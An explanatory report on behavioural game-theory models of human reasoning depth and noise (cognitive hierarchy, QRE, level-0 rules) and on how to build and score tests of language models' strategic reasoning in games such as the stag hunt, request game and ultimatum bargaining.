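Camerer, Ho and Chong suggested an average of 1.5 reasoning steps for the Poisson cognitive hierarchy. They offered it as a rough guess, but later researchers often cited it as a finding. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate for the same model is at most about half as large. Their paper gives two different 99% intervals, 0.51 to 0.59 in the introduction and 0.70 to 0.76 in the analysis. Only the smallest dataset, with 400 choices, supported the older figure.

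The Poisson cognitive hierarchy's estimated average of 0.73 steps implies that 48% of people are at level 0. Only level-0 players choose at random in this model, so every human mistake lowers the estimate, and it doesn't show that a typical person takes less than one step. In QCH, where players at every level can err, the best-fitting average is 1.12, which puts 33% of people at level 0. A tester who uses one model's average in the other will build the wrong population.

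Even a third is a larger share of level-0 players than many economists expect, and some studies assume there are none. Wright and Leyton-Brown point to an experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski that supports the higher figure without relying only on a fitted model. Teammates in a guessing game sent each other arguments for a choice, and the researchers classified the reasoning in these messages. They estimated that between 20% and 42% of players were at level 0.

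### What level-0 players do

If so many people don't reason about the other player, how they choose matters a good deal. In their study of level-0 behaviour, Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced uniform random choice with a weighted mixture of simple rules. They searched for the combination that best predicted held-out games and settled on four rules:

- Pick an action that could lead to the highest payoff.
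- Pick an action with the best guaranteed payoff.
- Pick an action that could lead to the most equal payoffs.
- In a symmetric game, pick the action that would pay most if the other player did the same.

The remaining weight stays on uniform random choice. Adding these rules greatly improved the predictions of level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and QCH, and the two weaker models gained most. Adding a fifth and sixth rule of the same kind further improved the fit to the training games but made predictions for held-out games worse.

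Fairness received the largest weight by far, which matches people's concern for equal shares in bargaining experiments. Fairness has no effect in the stag hunt, though, because either action can lead to equal payoffs. The highest payoff and the symmetric rule both favour stag, while the guaranteed payoff favours hare. With the fitted weights, level-0 players hunt stag more than half the time.

The improvement isn't enough to produce a cooperative population. Random choice keeps nearly half the weight, so level-0 players hunt stag at most about two thirds of the time. Hunting stag is the better reply only when the other player does so more than three quarters of the time, so level-1 players still lean towards hare, as do players at higher levels. A tester who wants mostly cooperative partners in this game can't get them from the general-purpose rules and would need to fit level 0 to data from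 people playing the stag hunt itself.

Richer level-0 rules also change what the other parameters mean. With the four rules, the estimated share of level-0 players stayed at 37%, the same as with uniform choice. A further version considered the size of the payoffs as well as which action ranked first. It predicted slightly better, but the estimated level-0 share rose to 65%, and the data could no longer identify the precision parameter, λ, because so few players were left whose choices depended on it.

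### How far the models fall short

Wright and Leyton-Brown's scores show which model is best, but not how much better a model could be. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) estimated this with a much larger experiment in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They generated 1,208 games with two actions per player and collected choices from both sides, which gave 2,416 decision problems. They recruited 4,673 Americans online, who made 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 different games, each against a new partner, and saw no results until the end.

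The researchers trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action directly from the payoffs, with no game theory built in. They scored each behavioural model on a scale they call completeness, where random choice gets 0% and the network gets 100%. The table also gives each model's typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of its average squared error on held-out games.

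| Model | Typical error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 40.3 | 24% |
| Random choice | 29.6 | 0% |
| QRE | 16.4 | 76.5% |
| Level-1 quantal response with risk aversion | 14.8 | 82% |
| Level-2 quantal response with risk aversion and separate beliefs about the other's noise | 13.5 | 86% |
| The same, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 10.4 | 96% |
| The same, with depth of reasoning also varying by game | 9.8 | 97% |
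| Neural network | 8.5 | 100% |

Nash equilibrium has a larger typical error than random choice because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action. Its completeness is above zero only because Zhu and colleagues calculated it from how well the predictions tracked differences between games.

The network has little room to improve because much of its remaining error is probably chance. People made about 39 choices in each decision problem, so if the true rate of choosing an option is 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by 8 points from sampling alone.

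An error of 13.5 points is good for a model with a few fixed parameters, but in a game like the stag hunt it can reverse the best reply. In 2×2 games, a tester who cares mainly about realism could use a network like this one as the opponent. The network produces exact probabilities, so regret is still easy to calculate, but it has no precision setting for making the opponent more or less skilled.

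Most of the shortfall came from holding precision fixed. Completeness rose from 86% to 94% when the researchers let a second network set the player's own precision for each game, and to 96% when they also let the player's belief about the other player's noise vary. Varying the depth of reasoning as well added only one more percentage point.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of the games that went with noisier choices. Choices were noisier when:

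- finding the equilibrium took more rounds of reasoning;
- the better action depended more heavily on what the other player did;
- the player's own payoffs varied more or had a higher maximum;
- the player's highest possible payoff exceeded the other player's by more.

Choices were less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff, as in a stag hunt when both hunters go for the stag. Together, the selected features explained about a third of the variation in estimated noise. In a follow-up experiment, people took longer and felt less certain in games that were more complex according to these features, although the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

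The researchers interpret these features as signs of difficulty, but some of them may have a simpler explanation. A player's maximum payoff, the variance of their payoffs and their advantage over the other player all grow if the player's payoffs get larger. People may give less weight to a one-cent difference when the other numbers in the table are large, whereas logit choice with a fixed λ assumes that they always give it the same weight.

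The results are less informative about depth of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues related the features only to noise, so they didn't identify what makes people reason more deeply. Two-action games also make it hard to tell levels apart, because many levels must choose the same action. QRE, which assumes unlimited reasoning, scored 86% when risk aversion and separate beliefs about noise were added, the same as the level-2 model with those additions.

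### Whether strategic reasoning is needed

In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) designed a neural network to test whether levels are necessary or whether a rich enough set of simple rules could predict everything. An earlier network, GameNet, learned its own level-0 rule from data and fed it into a model of higher levels. d'Eon and colleagues proved that this supposed level 0 could itself work out the other player's favourite action and respond to it, so GameNet's success couldn't settle the question.

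ElementaryNet closes this loophole by restricting the information level 0 receives. For every outcome of the game, it combines the two players' payoffs into a single number, such as their sum or difference, before any complex processing. The model runs several such networks in parallel and averages their predictions. A player who reasons strategically has to use the other player's payoffs to predict that player's move, then use their own payoffs to respond. No single part of ElementaryNet has the information to do both, so the model must either ignore the other player's payoffs or choose some terrible actions with a probability that never falls to zero.

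The researchers trained and tested the models 250 times on different splits of 366 games, with 26,553 choices from twelve studies. On its own, ElementaryNet predicted worse than the basic two-parameter QCH with a random level 0. Adding one level of quantal response made its predictions much better, and about as good as GameNet's. People's choices in these games therefore show signs of strategic reasoning that the simple rules can't reproduce.

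However, adding second and third levels of reasoning made ElementaryNet's predictions substantially worse, possibly because of overfitting. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison, by contrast, quantal level-k predicted much worse without a level 2. The difference may come from level 0. Higher levels can make up for some of the faults of a uniformly random level 0, and a more realistic level 0 has fewer faults to make up for. The best-fitting number of levels therefore does not directly measure how far people think ahead.

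### Whether QRE can fit anything

A separate objection to the evidence for QRE is that a close fit to human data may reveal nothing about whether people play as the model describes. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008), Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed that the model can fit any behaviour when its errors are unrestricted. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the model's ability to fit data, as researchers usually measured it, "uninformative".

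A researcher who is free to invent a new pattern of errors for every game can always find one that makes QRE fit the observed play, as the stag hunt shows. Suppose 60% of people hunt stag, one of the rates that logit QRE can't produce at any precision. Suppose also that hunters judge hare correctly but misjudge stag, which is worth 2.4. Each hunter has a 60% chance of overrating stag by 1 and a 40% chance of underrating it by 1.5. These errors average zero, so hunters have no overall bias towards stag. Yet 60% of them value stag at 3.4 and choose it, while the other 40% value it at 0.9 and choose hare, so the population is in a QRE at exactly the observed rate.

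One reply is to restrict how people may respond to payoffs. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey accept that QRE needs restrictions and propose four:

- Every action has some chance of being chosen.
- Small changes in expected payoffs produce only small changes in the probabilities.
- Raising an action's expected payoff makes that action more likely.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

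The last condition rules out the 60% solution, because hare has the higher expected payoff. The logit formula and many others meet all four conditions, so a researcher can test the general idea without assuming logit.

The restricted model, regular QRE, is testable and can fail to predict human play. *S Equilibrium* (2023) reports a game in which most people chose the same action and no regular QRE could match their choices. In another game in the same paper, logit QRE matched the average choices perfectly.

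Another reply is to allow unusual errors but require them to stay the same from game to game. Suppose the hunters with the odd errors face a new stag hunt in which hunting hare yields 3.5 instead of 3. The 60% who overrate stag would value it at 3.4, which is less than hare. If their errors haven't changed, the only QRE left has everybody hunting hare, so the theory predicts that the share hunting stag will fall from 60% to zero. An experiment could easily contradict that prediction.

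*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) develops a test of this kind for a set of related games. It also shows that the restrictions on responses can produce sharp predictions. In one of its games, both players choose each of three actions exactly a third of the time in every regular QRE, whatever the precision.

Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison is stricter still, because it uses the logit formula and requires a single λ to predict held-out games. QRE could fail that test, and it predicted the pooled data less well than quantal level-k did. The objection is therefore strongest against studies that fit QRE separately to each game and treat the close fit as evidence for it. It doesn't affect the use of QRE as a controlled probe.

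### Carrying λ over to a new test

A tester who wants a human-like opponent has to choose a λ, often for a game that nobody has studied. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest parameter values for QCH, including a λ of 0.20 for payoffs in cents, but advise refitting them for each application.

For a new game of a familiar type, a λ estimated from other games is a reasonable start. QCH beat the original quantal level-k model across 142 games using a single value. Fixed parameters were less accurate in Zhu and colleagues' games, where the typical error was 13.5 points, compared with 10.4 when noise could vary by game. A λ taken from other games will probably make the opponent too precise in complicated games and too noisy in simple ones.

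The evidence that the models can predict new people's choices is encouraging only for people who resemble the original participants. Zhu and colleagues fitted their models to the main experiment and then predicted the choices of 1,008 new participants in 500 new games. The fixed level-2 model's typical error was 12.6 points, slightly lower than before. But both groups were Americans from the same recruitment website, playing for the same stakes. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates differed between datasets, and Nash equilibrium predicted the play of the finance and accounting students unusually well. A λ estimated from online volunteers may be too low for professional negotiators.

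The evidence is most limited for higher stakes. Zhu and colleagues paid a bonus of at most 50 cents. Some participants in the older experiments could earn more than $30 in a session, but individual points were worth only one to ten cents. Neither dataset was designed to compare the same game at low and high stakes. A λ of 0.20 for each cent of payoff implies that people almost never make a mistake that costs several dollars, but these data are not good evidence for that.

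How much the uncertainty about λ matters depends on the game. If each unit in the stag hunt is worth five cents, a λ of 0.20 for each cent is equivalent to a λ of 1 for each unit. QCH then predicts that 32% of people hunt stag, compared with 41% if the true λ is half as large and 21% if it is twice as large. Hare is the best reply in all three cases, although the regret of an agent that hunts stag ranges from 1.4 to 2.1. Against the quantal responder that is certain its partner will hunt stag, however, the best reply changes at a λ of about 1.1, so a small error in λ could change which reply is best.

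A tester can make this calculation before running any agents. If the best reply stays the same over the plausible range of λ, a borrowed value is enough to check whether an agent makes the right choice. If the best reply changes, the tester needs human data from the game itself. A pilot with 100 people, each making one choice, would measure the share hunting stag with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a population that hunts stag 30% of the time from one that does so 90% of the time, but not 73% from 77%, which fall on opposite sides of the point where the best reply changes.

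## How is a behavioural model turned into a test, and what have such tests found?

To build a test from a behavioural model, a researcher must choose the games and opponents, what to tell the tested agent and how to score its choices. The scoring rule can affect the results as much as the agent's ability does. When Zhang and Sarkar replaced descriptions of the opponent with records of its play, three of their four language models fell from above 80% accuracy to below 3% in one bargaining game. The scoring rule probably explains most of that fall.

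### Building the test

A useful game has different best replies to different opponents. The stag hunt can test whether an agent responds to its partner's precision, but not to its partner's level, since every level above 0 hunts hare. The wrong reply should also lower the agent's payoff enough to matter. Against the quantal responder that is sure its partner will hunt stag, the wrong reply lowers the payoff by 0.08 at a precision of 1 and by 0.8 at a precision of 3. Mistakes at the lower precision are therefore weak evidence about the agent.

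The choice of opponents depends on the purpose of the test. If they stand in for people, the tester draws their reasoning levels in the proportions that fit human data. With an average of 1.12 reasoning steps, only one opponent in ten is at level 3 or above. That is too few for a test of reasoning depth, so the tester would instead give each level the same number of trials. Such a test also needs opponents whose precision varies from near-random to near-perfect play, whereas for stand-ins the tester uses the fitted precision and the plausible range around it.

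The payoffs then need a common scale, as explained earlier. Even after rescaling, the same λ can make the opponent almost predictable in one game and erratic in another, so it helps to check how often it makes its most common move in each game.

The tested agent may receive a description of the opponent, a record of its past moves, or no information. Suppose the opponent hunts stag 90% of the time. An agent that is given this figure only has to compare an expected payoff of 3.6 for hunting stag with 3 for hunting hare. An agent that sees 30 past moves, about 27 of them stag, has to estimate the figure first. An agent that knows nothing about its partner can't work out the right reply, so its score measures only whether its assumptions about strangers fit this partner.

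A test should judge an agent against the best it could have done with the information it had. Suppose half the opponents hunt stag 95% of the time, the other half do so 30% of the time, and the agent can't tell them apart. Opponents then hunt stag 62.5% of the time on average, so the agent's best policy is to hunt hare. If the tester calculates regret separately for each kind of opponent, the agent will still show a regret of 0.8 against the first kind, which it could have avoided only by losing more against the second.

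*Beyond Successful Play* distinguishes testing an agent in live play from testing it on fixed histories. In live play, the agent's choices affect the opponent's later behaviour and what the agent observes. With a fixed history, every agent faces the same sequence of past moves, which makes scores easier to compare.

The format of the record can matter too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares tables of past moves with narrative accounts, each with and without summary statistics. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models that anyone can download and found that changes in presentation alone altered behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. However, swapping the order of two actions on a list reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage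 points. Shuffling the order from trial to trial guards against this order effect.

The correct reply is the best response to the opponent's actual probabilities. If two actions tie for best, either is correct, and *Beyond Successful Play* scores both as correct.

Language models answer partly at random, so each case needs many trials, but repeating the same case adds less information than it seems to. Zhang and Sarkar ran every case 20 times with the same prompt and the same record of play. When they accounted for this repetition, the confidence intervals for individual models typically became about four times wider. Drawing a new record of play for each trial would reduce the problem.

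Some answers will be unreadable. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the program retries once and then records a defection, so a formatting error looks like hostile play. Reporting invalid answers separately is safer.

### Four measures and a worked case

Regret, which the first section introduced, can be written as a formula:

Regret = max U(a) − Σ P(a)·U(a)

U(a) is again the expected payoff of action a, and P(a) is the probability that the tested agent chooses it. Three other measures are useful in games where interests overlap:

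- Joint payoff is the sum of both players' expected payoffs.
- The cooperation rate is the share of choices in which the tested agent takes the cooperative action.
- The opponent's loss is the expected payoff it would have received if the tested agent had made its best response, minus what it actually received in expectation.

These measures can differ widely for the same choice. Suppose again that the opponent hunts stag 90% of the time. If the tested agent hunts stag, its expected payoff is 3.6 and the opponent's is 3.9, for a total of 7.5. If it hunts hare, its expected payoff is 3 and the opponent's is only 0.3, because the opponent usually hunts stag alone, for a total of 3.3. Hunting hare therefore lowers the tested agent's expected payoff by 0.6, the opponent's by 3.6 and the total by 4.2.

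A hare hunter earns 83% of its maximum payoff, while the pair earns 44% of its maximum. Most of the loss falls on the partner, so a score based only on the agent's own payoff doesn't count most of it.

The table shows how these losses change with the precision of an opponent that is a quantal responder and is sure its partner will hunt stag. This opponent hunts stag 90% of the time at a precision of about 2.2. A negative loss is a gain.

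| Opponent's precision | Opponent hunts stag | Cost to the agent of hunting hare instead of stag | Cost to the opponent | Cost to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

In the first two rows, the agent does better for itself by hunting hare, but the pair does better if the agent hunts stag. An agent told to maximise its own payoff is right to hunt hare, so a low joint payoff doesn't always indicate poor reasoning. The tester has to decide in advance whose payoff the agent should maximise and state this in the instructions.

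A single average over these rows would not show whether the agent switches strategy near 1.1, where the best response changes, because an agent that always hunts stag or always hunts hare does well in part of the range.

The cooperation rate has the same weakness when used alone. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) use it in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but warn that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean good play. An agent that always hunts stag has a perfect cooperation rate, but loses 1 point per game on average against a partner who chooses at random.

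They also measure how soon an agent understands its opponent, by finding the round after which it earns at least as much as the opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. This measure would be misleading in a stag hunt, because a hare hunter never earns less than its partner and so would appear to understand every partner from the first round.

None of these measures shows why an agent chose badly. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separate strategic thinking into forming beliefs about others, evaluating actions and choosing based on those beliefs. If a partner hunts stag 90% of the time, an agent that forecasts 60% and hunts hare has chosen correctly given a bad forecast, while one that forecasts 90% and still hunts hare has chosen badly despite a good forecast. Both have a regret of 0.6. *Beyond Successful Play* distinguishes these errors by comparing the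 agent's forecast with the simulator's true probability, and its action with the best response to that forecast.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models played an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, against a computer employer that decides whether to inspect. Asking the models to predict the employer's move before choosing raised the average payoff of all three models tested with and without this step. Yet only GPT-4.1 predicted the move better than a coin toss. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than a coin toss, and its average payoff still rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Groups that switched between actions more often tended to earn more, so a higher payoff here may reflect less predictable play as well as better forecasts.

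### Zhang and Sarkar's test of reasoning depth

To measure how deeply an agent reasons, a tester needs a game in which each depth leads to a different move. Zhang and Sarkar show that an item-division negotiation from earlier research on language models does not meet this requirement. In their simplified version, two players each claim items from a pool and receive them only if the claims are compatible. If a level-0 player claims three of five books, level 1 claims the remaining two, and level 2, expecting a claim for two, claims three. A claim for three could therefore come from no reasoning or from two steps of it.

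Zhang and Sarkar call their requirement "level-K distinguishability". It means that no two depths from 0 to K produce the same action. With a limited number of actions, the chain of best responses must eventually repeat, so every game has a maximum depth. Their four games are:

- **The request game.** This is the game from the first section, in which each level undercuts the one below by 2, from 70 down to 50, to earn a bonus of 24.
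- **An all-pay auction.** Two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids whether they win or not. In a tie, each receives 6. Level 0 bids nothing, and each higher level bids one more than the level below.
- **A Nash demand game.** Two players each demand between 1 and 20 from a prize of 20. Both get what they ask for if the demands add up to 20 or less. If not, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it, and the other player gets nothing. Equal demands that exceed the prize also earn nothing. Level 0 demands 20, and each level demands one less, down to 11 at level 9.
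- **A ring game.** Five players sit in a circle, and each requests a number from 1 to 20. A request exactly 3 below the left neighbour's earns a bonus of 10, and one exactly 7 above the right neighbour's earns a bonus of 3. From level 0 to level 9, the requests are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13.

In three of the four games, each answer differs from the last by a constant amount, so a model could work out one step and extend the pattern. This shortcut fails in the ring game, where extending the pattern after 20, 17, 14 and 11 gives 8, but the correct next request is 18.

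The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. As the first section described, in each trial the model had either a description of its opponent or 30 of the opponent's past moves, drawn at one of three precisions. They repeated every combination 20 times, for a total of about 12,800 trials.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first number in each pair is for descriptions, and the second is for records of play at a precision of 10.

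| Language model | Request game | All-pay auction | Nash demand game | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

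When given descriptions, three of the four models were accurate well beyond the depths people usually reach. Two of them scored about 86% in the ring game, so they were doing more than extending a simple pattern.

Sonnet usually stopped one step short once the opponent was at level 4 or above. Another language model, which didn't see the final answer, extracted the chain of reasoning from each model's written thoughts. Sonnet's individual steps were correct, but its chains were the wrong length. The wording of the descriptions also changed at level 4, from phrases such as "a basic strategic thinker" to explicit level numbers. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of this change from that of greater depth. In two games, Sonnet did better with records than with descriptions, which also suggests that it had trouble counting levels in the text.

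Results from records depended heavily on precision. In the request game, a level-1 opponent makes its most common request, 68, about 10% of the time at a precision of 1, 30% at 3 and 96% at 10. Thirty moves therefore contain little information about the opponent's level at the lowest precision. Zhang and Sarkar's overall accuracy of 31.9% implies that the models averaged about 5% at precisions of 1 and 3, roughly the same as guessing.

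The models did better with records when their written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about their own choice. For example, Sonnet was right in 40% of these trials, which made up only 6% of its total, and in 19% of the rest. Such reasoning may not have caused the improvement, because an orderly record could both prompt a model to think about the opponent's reasoning and make the correct answer easier to find.

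### Why accuracy collapsed in the Nash demand game

Problems at the two ends of the test may explain part of the drop below 3%, but they affect only two of the ten depths, so they could lower accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The level-0 opponent is described as greedy, but in the records it demands a random amount. The scored answer is still 19, the best response to a greedy demand of 20. At the other end, undercutting by 1 is no longer the best response. A player who expects a demand of 11 would receive 8 by demanding 10, but 9 by demanding the remaining 9, so the correct answer is 9.

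Zhang and Sarkar have a rule for choosing between equally good replies, but no ties arise in the sequences they use, so tie-breaking explains none of the drop.

Accepting only one answer as correct is a much more serious problem. The scoring rule accepts only the best response to the opponent's most likely move, but the opponent in the records often makes a different one. At a precision of 10, a level-1 opponent in the Nash demand game demands 19 about 41% of the time, 18 about 24%, 17 about 14% and 16 about 8%. The answer scored as correct is 18, which earns 14.4 if the opponent demands 19 but nothing if the opponent demands 18 or slightly less, so its expected payoff is about 5.9. The test counts a demand of 15 as wrong, even though its expected payoff is about 10.5. That demand earns less when it succeeds, but it succeeds far more often.

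Repeating the same calculation for every opponent gives the score of an ideal agent that knows the opponent's exact probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The next table compares this agent with the language models at a precision of 10.

| Game | Language models' accuracy | Ideal agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Request game | 80.5–90.5% | 80% |
| Ring game | 55.0–65.6% | 44% |
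| All-pay auction | 10–18% | 10% |
| Nash demand game | 0.5–2.5% | 0% |

The ideal agent would have no regret in any of these games, but its accuracy would range from 80% down to 0% across them, with the games ranked in the same order as for the models. The models' accuracy of below 3% in the Nash demand game is therefore not evidence that they failed to understand the records.

The comparison doesn't prove that the language models understood them either, because a model can miss the scored answer in many ways. In the auction, the best bid is usually one above the scored bid, since a slightly higher bid also beats opponents that overbid. The ideal agent would be within one level of the scored answer 90% of the time, compared with 77.5% to 89.5% of trials for the language models.

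In the deepest version of the request game, Zhang and Sarkar found that the models usually identified the opponent correctly but, in 64 of 80 trials, requested 70 instead of 50, the answer scored as correct. They interpret this error as falling back on the naive choice. But a request of 70 guarantees 70, while a request of 50 has an expected payoff of about 68, because the opponent makes the move that earns the bonus only about three quarters of the time.

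Zhang and Sarkar rescaled the payoffs, but this didn't prevent the problem. At a precision of 10, a level-1 opponent still makes its favourite move 96% of the time in the request game and 41% of the time in the Nash demand game. Responding to that move works well in the request game but badly in the Nash demand game.

Regret would be a fairer score, and researchers could calculate it from the trial logs that Zhang and Sarkar released. A tester who wants to keep a single correct action could instead compute the best response to the opponent's whole distribution of moves, then check that this response is clearly better than the alternatives and still differs between levels.

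Live play provides more direct evidence that a language model can infer how an opponent reasons. Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 play 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three computer opponents, at levels 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed human participants. Players scored points for winning rounds, so an effective reply counted even if it was unexpected. But these opponents reasoned much less deeply than Zhang and Sarkar's, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5 would handle a level-7 opponent.

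### Familiar games

A language model may also do well because it was trained on text about the game. Researchers have published the rules, equilibria and typical human choices of famous games many times, and much of that text is probably in the training data. This is one form of contamination, in which an agent has been trained on the material meant to test it.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested the language model Qwen3.5-9B on zero-sum games. It solved well-known games perfectly, but when they gave it unnamed tables of random payoffs, it found an approximate equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Choosing the single action with the best guaranteed payoff would have succeeded in 72% of the two-action games.

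The result comes from one small model, which had to write out a complete strategy for both players in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid answer only 8% of the time, so Nie and colleagues don't treat its low score as a measure of reasoning. The study shows that success in famous games can be misleading, but we can infer little from it about how well the strongest current models would do in unfamiliar ones.

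A model that has seen many versions of a game could recognise it from the payoff table, even without its name. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the name and any mention of prison out of its prompts, but the actions are still C and D, and the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 have the usual structure.

A stronger method is to change the payoffs so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. Georgousis and colleagues do this by turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and in a separate test they change only the labels. A model that understands the game should play differently after the first change but not after the second. They report that the models had trouble adapting to altered incentives. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

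Bin Tareaf applies the method to several famous experiments. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. In a bargaining game, he gives the player who receives an offer 40 points for rejecting it. Only one of the twelve models then switched from rejecting to accepting offers at the right point, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason.

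Zhang and Sarkar's request game is an altered version of a famous experiment, the 11–20 game, in which a player earns a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly 1 less than the other player. Level 0 requests 20, level 1 requests 19, and so on. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), the original researchers concluded that a mixture of levels 0 to 3 and random choosers best explained how people played. The most common human choice was 17, the level-3 request. A model that repeated the published reasoning in Zhang and Sarkar's version would request 1 less than its opponent instead of 2 less. Against an opponent who requests 70, it would request 69 and earn 77, when requesting 68 would earn 92. When given descriptions of the opponent, three of the four models answered correctly about 90% of the time, so they can't have been relying only on memory of the original game.

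Language models can reproduce a familiar experimental result because they recall it or because of how the test is set up. In a well-known coordination experiment, people meet in random pairs and gradually settle on a shared name for something. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that when language models do the same, observers can't tell whether a convention has emerged or the models are reproducing what they have read. Bin Tareaf found that showing all the agents the possible names in the same order also made coordination easier. When he gave each agent its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement reliably but took one and a half to two and a half times as long.

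Generating new games automatically avoids dependence on any one published example. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) generates two-player zero-sum games for this purpose. Zero-sum games leave no room for mutual gain, so tests of cooperation need generated games in which the players' interests partly coincide. Even a small change to the stag hunt would help. If a hare is worth 1 instead of 3, the best reply to a partner who chooses at random is to hunt stag, which is worth 2 on average. A model that had only learned that hare is the safe choice would wrongly choose hare.

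## What makes a realistic bargaining opponent?

In bargaining, unlike in the stag hunt, people sometimes turn down a profitable offer on purpose. A logit opponent whose choices depend only on its own payoff can also turn one down, but only by mistake. To resemble a person, a bargaining opponent needs an aversion to unequal splits as well as noise. A tested agent can look skilful or foolish depending on how strong the tester makes that aversion.

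### Two standard games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Suppose there are 10 units to divide and offers must be whole numbers. A responder who cares only about money and never errs will accept 1 unit, because 1 is better than 0, so the proposer should offer 1 and keep 9. People don't play this way. *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (Madadi Asl and Sadeghi, 2025) cites experiments in industrialised societies in which accepted offers averaged around 40–50% of the total.

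A responder has already seen the offer, so unlike a player in the Nash demand game, it doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. A level-1 responder and a level-10 responder therefore behave alike. Their choices depend only on how they value accepting and rejecting the offer, and on how reliably they choose the option they value more.

Alternating-offer games let the responder make a counteroffer. In the two-stage version, if the second player rejects the first offer, the sum shrinks and the second player proposes how to divide what is left. The first player then accepts or rejects that proposal. Suppose 10 units shrink to 4. If both players are selfish and calculate exactly, the second can get practically all 4 units in the final stage, so the first should offer 4 at the start.

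In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved an open-ended version in which the players take turns making offers until they agree. If the sum loses 10% of its value with each rejection, the first proposer should ask for about 53% and the other player should accept at once. But *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining* (Vollstädt, 2011) points out that experiments have regularly found repeated rejections and wasteful delays, even when both players have complete information. In Vollstädt's own experiment, these delays were worse when one player had more power than the other.

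### A responder who dislikes unequal splits

The usual formula for this dislike comes from a 1999 paper by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

U = own share − α·(amount by which the other is ahead) − β·(amount by which the player is ahead)

The weight α represents envy and β represents guilt. At most one of the two amounts is above zero, since only one player can be ahead. To add noise, the tester puts U into the logit formula in place of money. Rejection leaves both players with nothing and no gap between them, so its value is 0, and the chance of acceptance is:

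P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·U))

If both weights are one half, the responder subtracts half the gap between the shares. An offer of 2 leaves the proposer with 8, a gap of 6, so it is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to the responder, who would rather both got nothing. An offer of 3 leaves a gap of 4, so it is worth 3 − 2 = 1.

The table compares this responder with a selfish one, both with a precision of 1. Each cell gives the chance of acceptance, then the proposer's expected payoff.

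| Offer | Selfish responder | Responder who subtracts half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73%, 6.58 | 5%, 0.43 |
| 2 | 88%, 7.05 | 27%, 2.15 |
| 3 | 95%, 6.67 | 73%, 5.12 |
| 4 | 98%, 5.89 | 95%, 5.72 |
| 5 | 99%, 4.97 | 99%, 4.97 |

The best offer to the selfish responder is 2. Offering 2 instead of 1 leaves the proposer with one unit less if the responder accepts, but it raises the chance of acceptance from 73% to 88%, so the proposer's expected payoff is slightly higher. The best offer to the fair-minded responder is 4.

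Suppose a tested agent always offers 2. Against a selfish responder who never errs, it gives away 1 unit more than it needs to. Against the noisy selfish responder, its offer is optimal. Against the fair-minded responder, it has a regret of 3.56 because the responder rejects nearly three quarters of its offers, and a tester would probably call it too tough. An agent that always offers 4 has regrets of 3, about 1.15 and 0 against the same three responders. Each agent behaves the same way against all three, so the verdict depends entirely on the tester's model of the responder.

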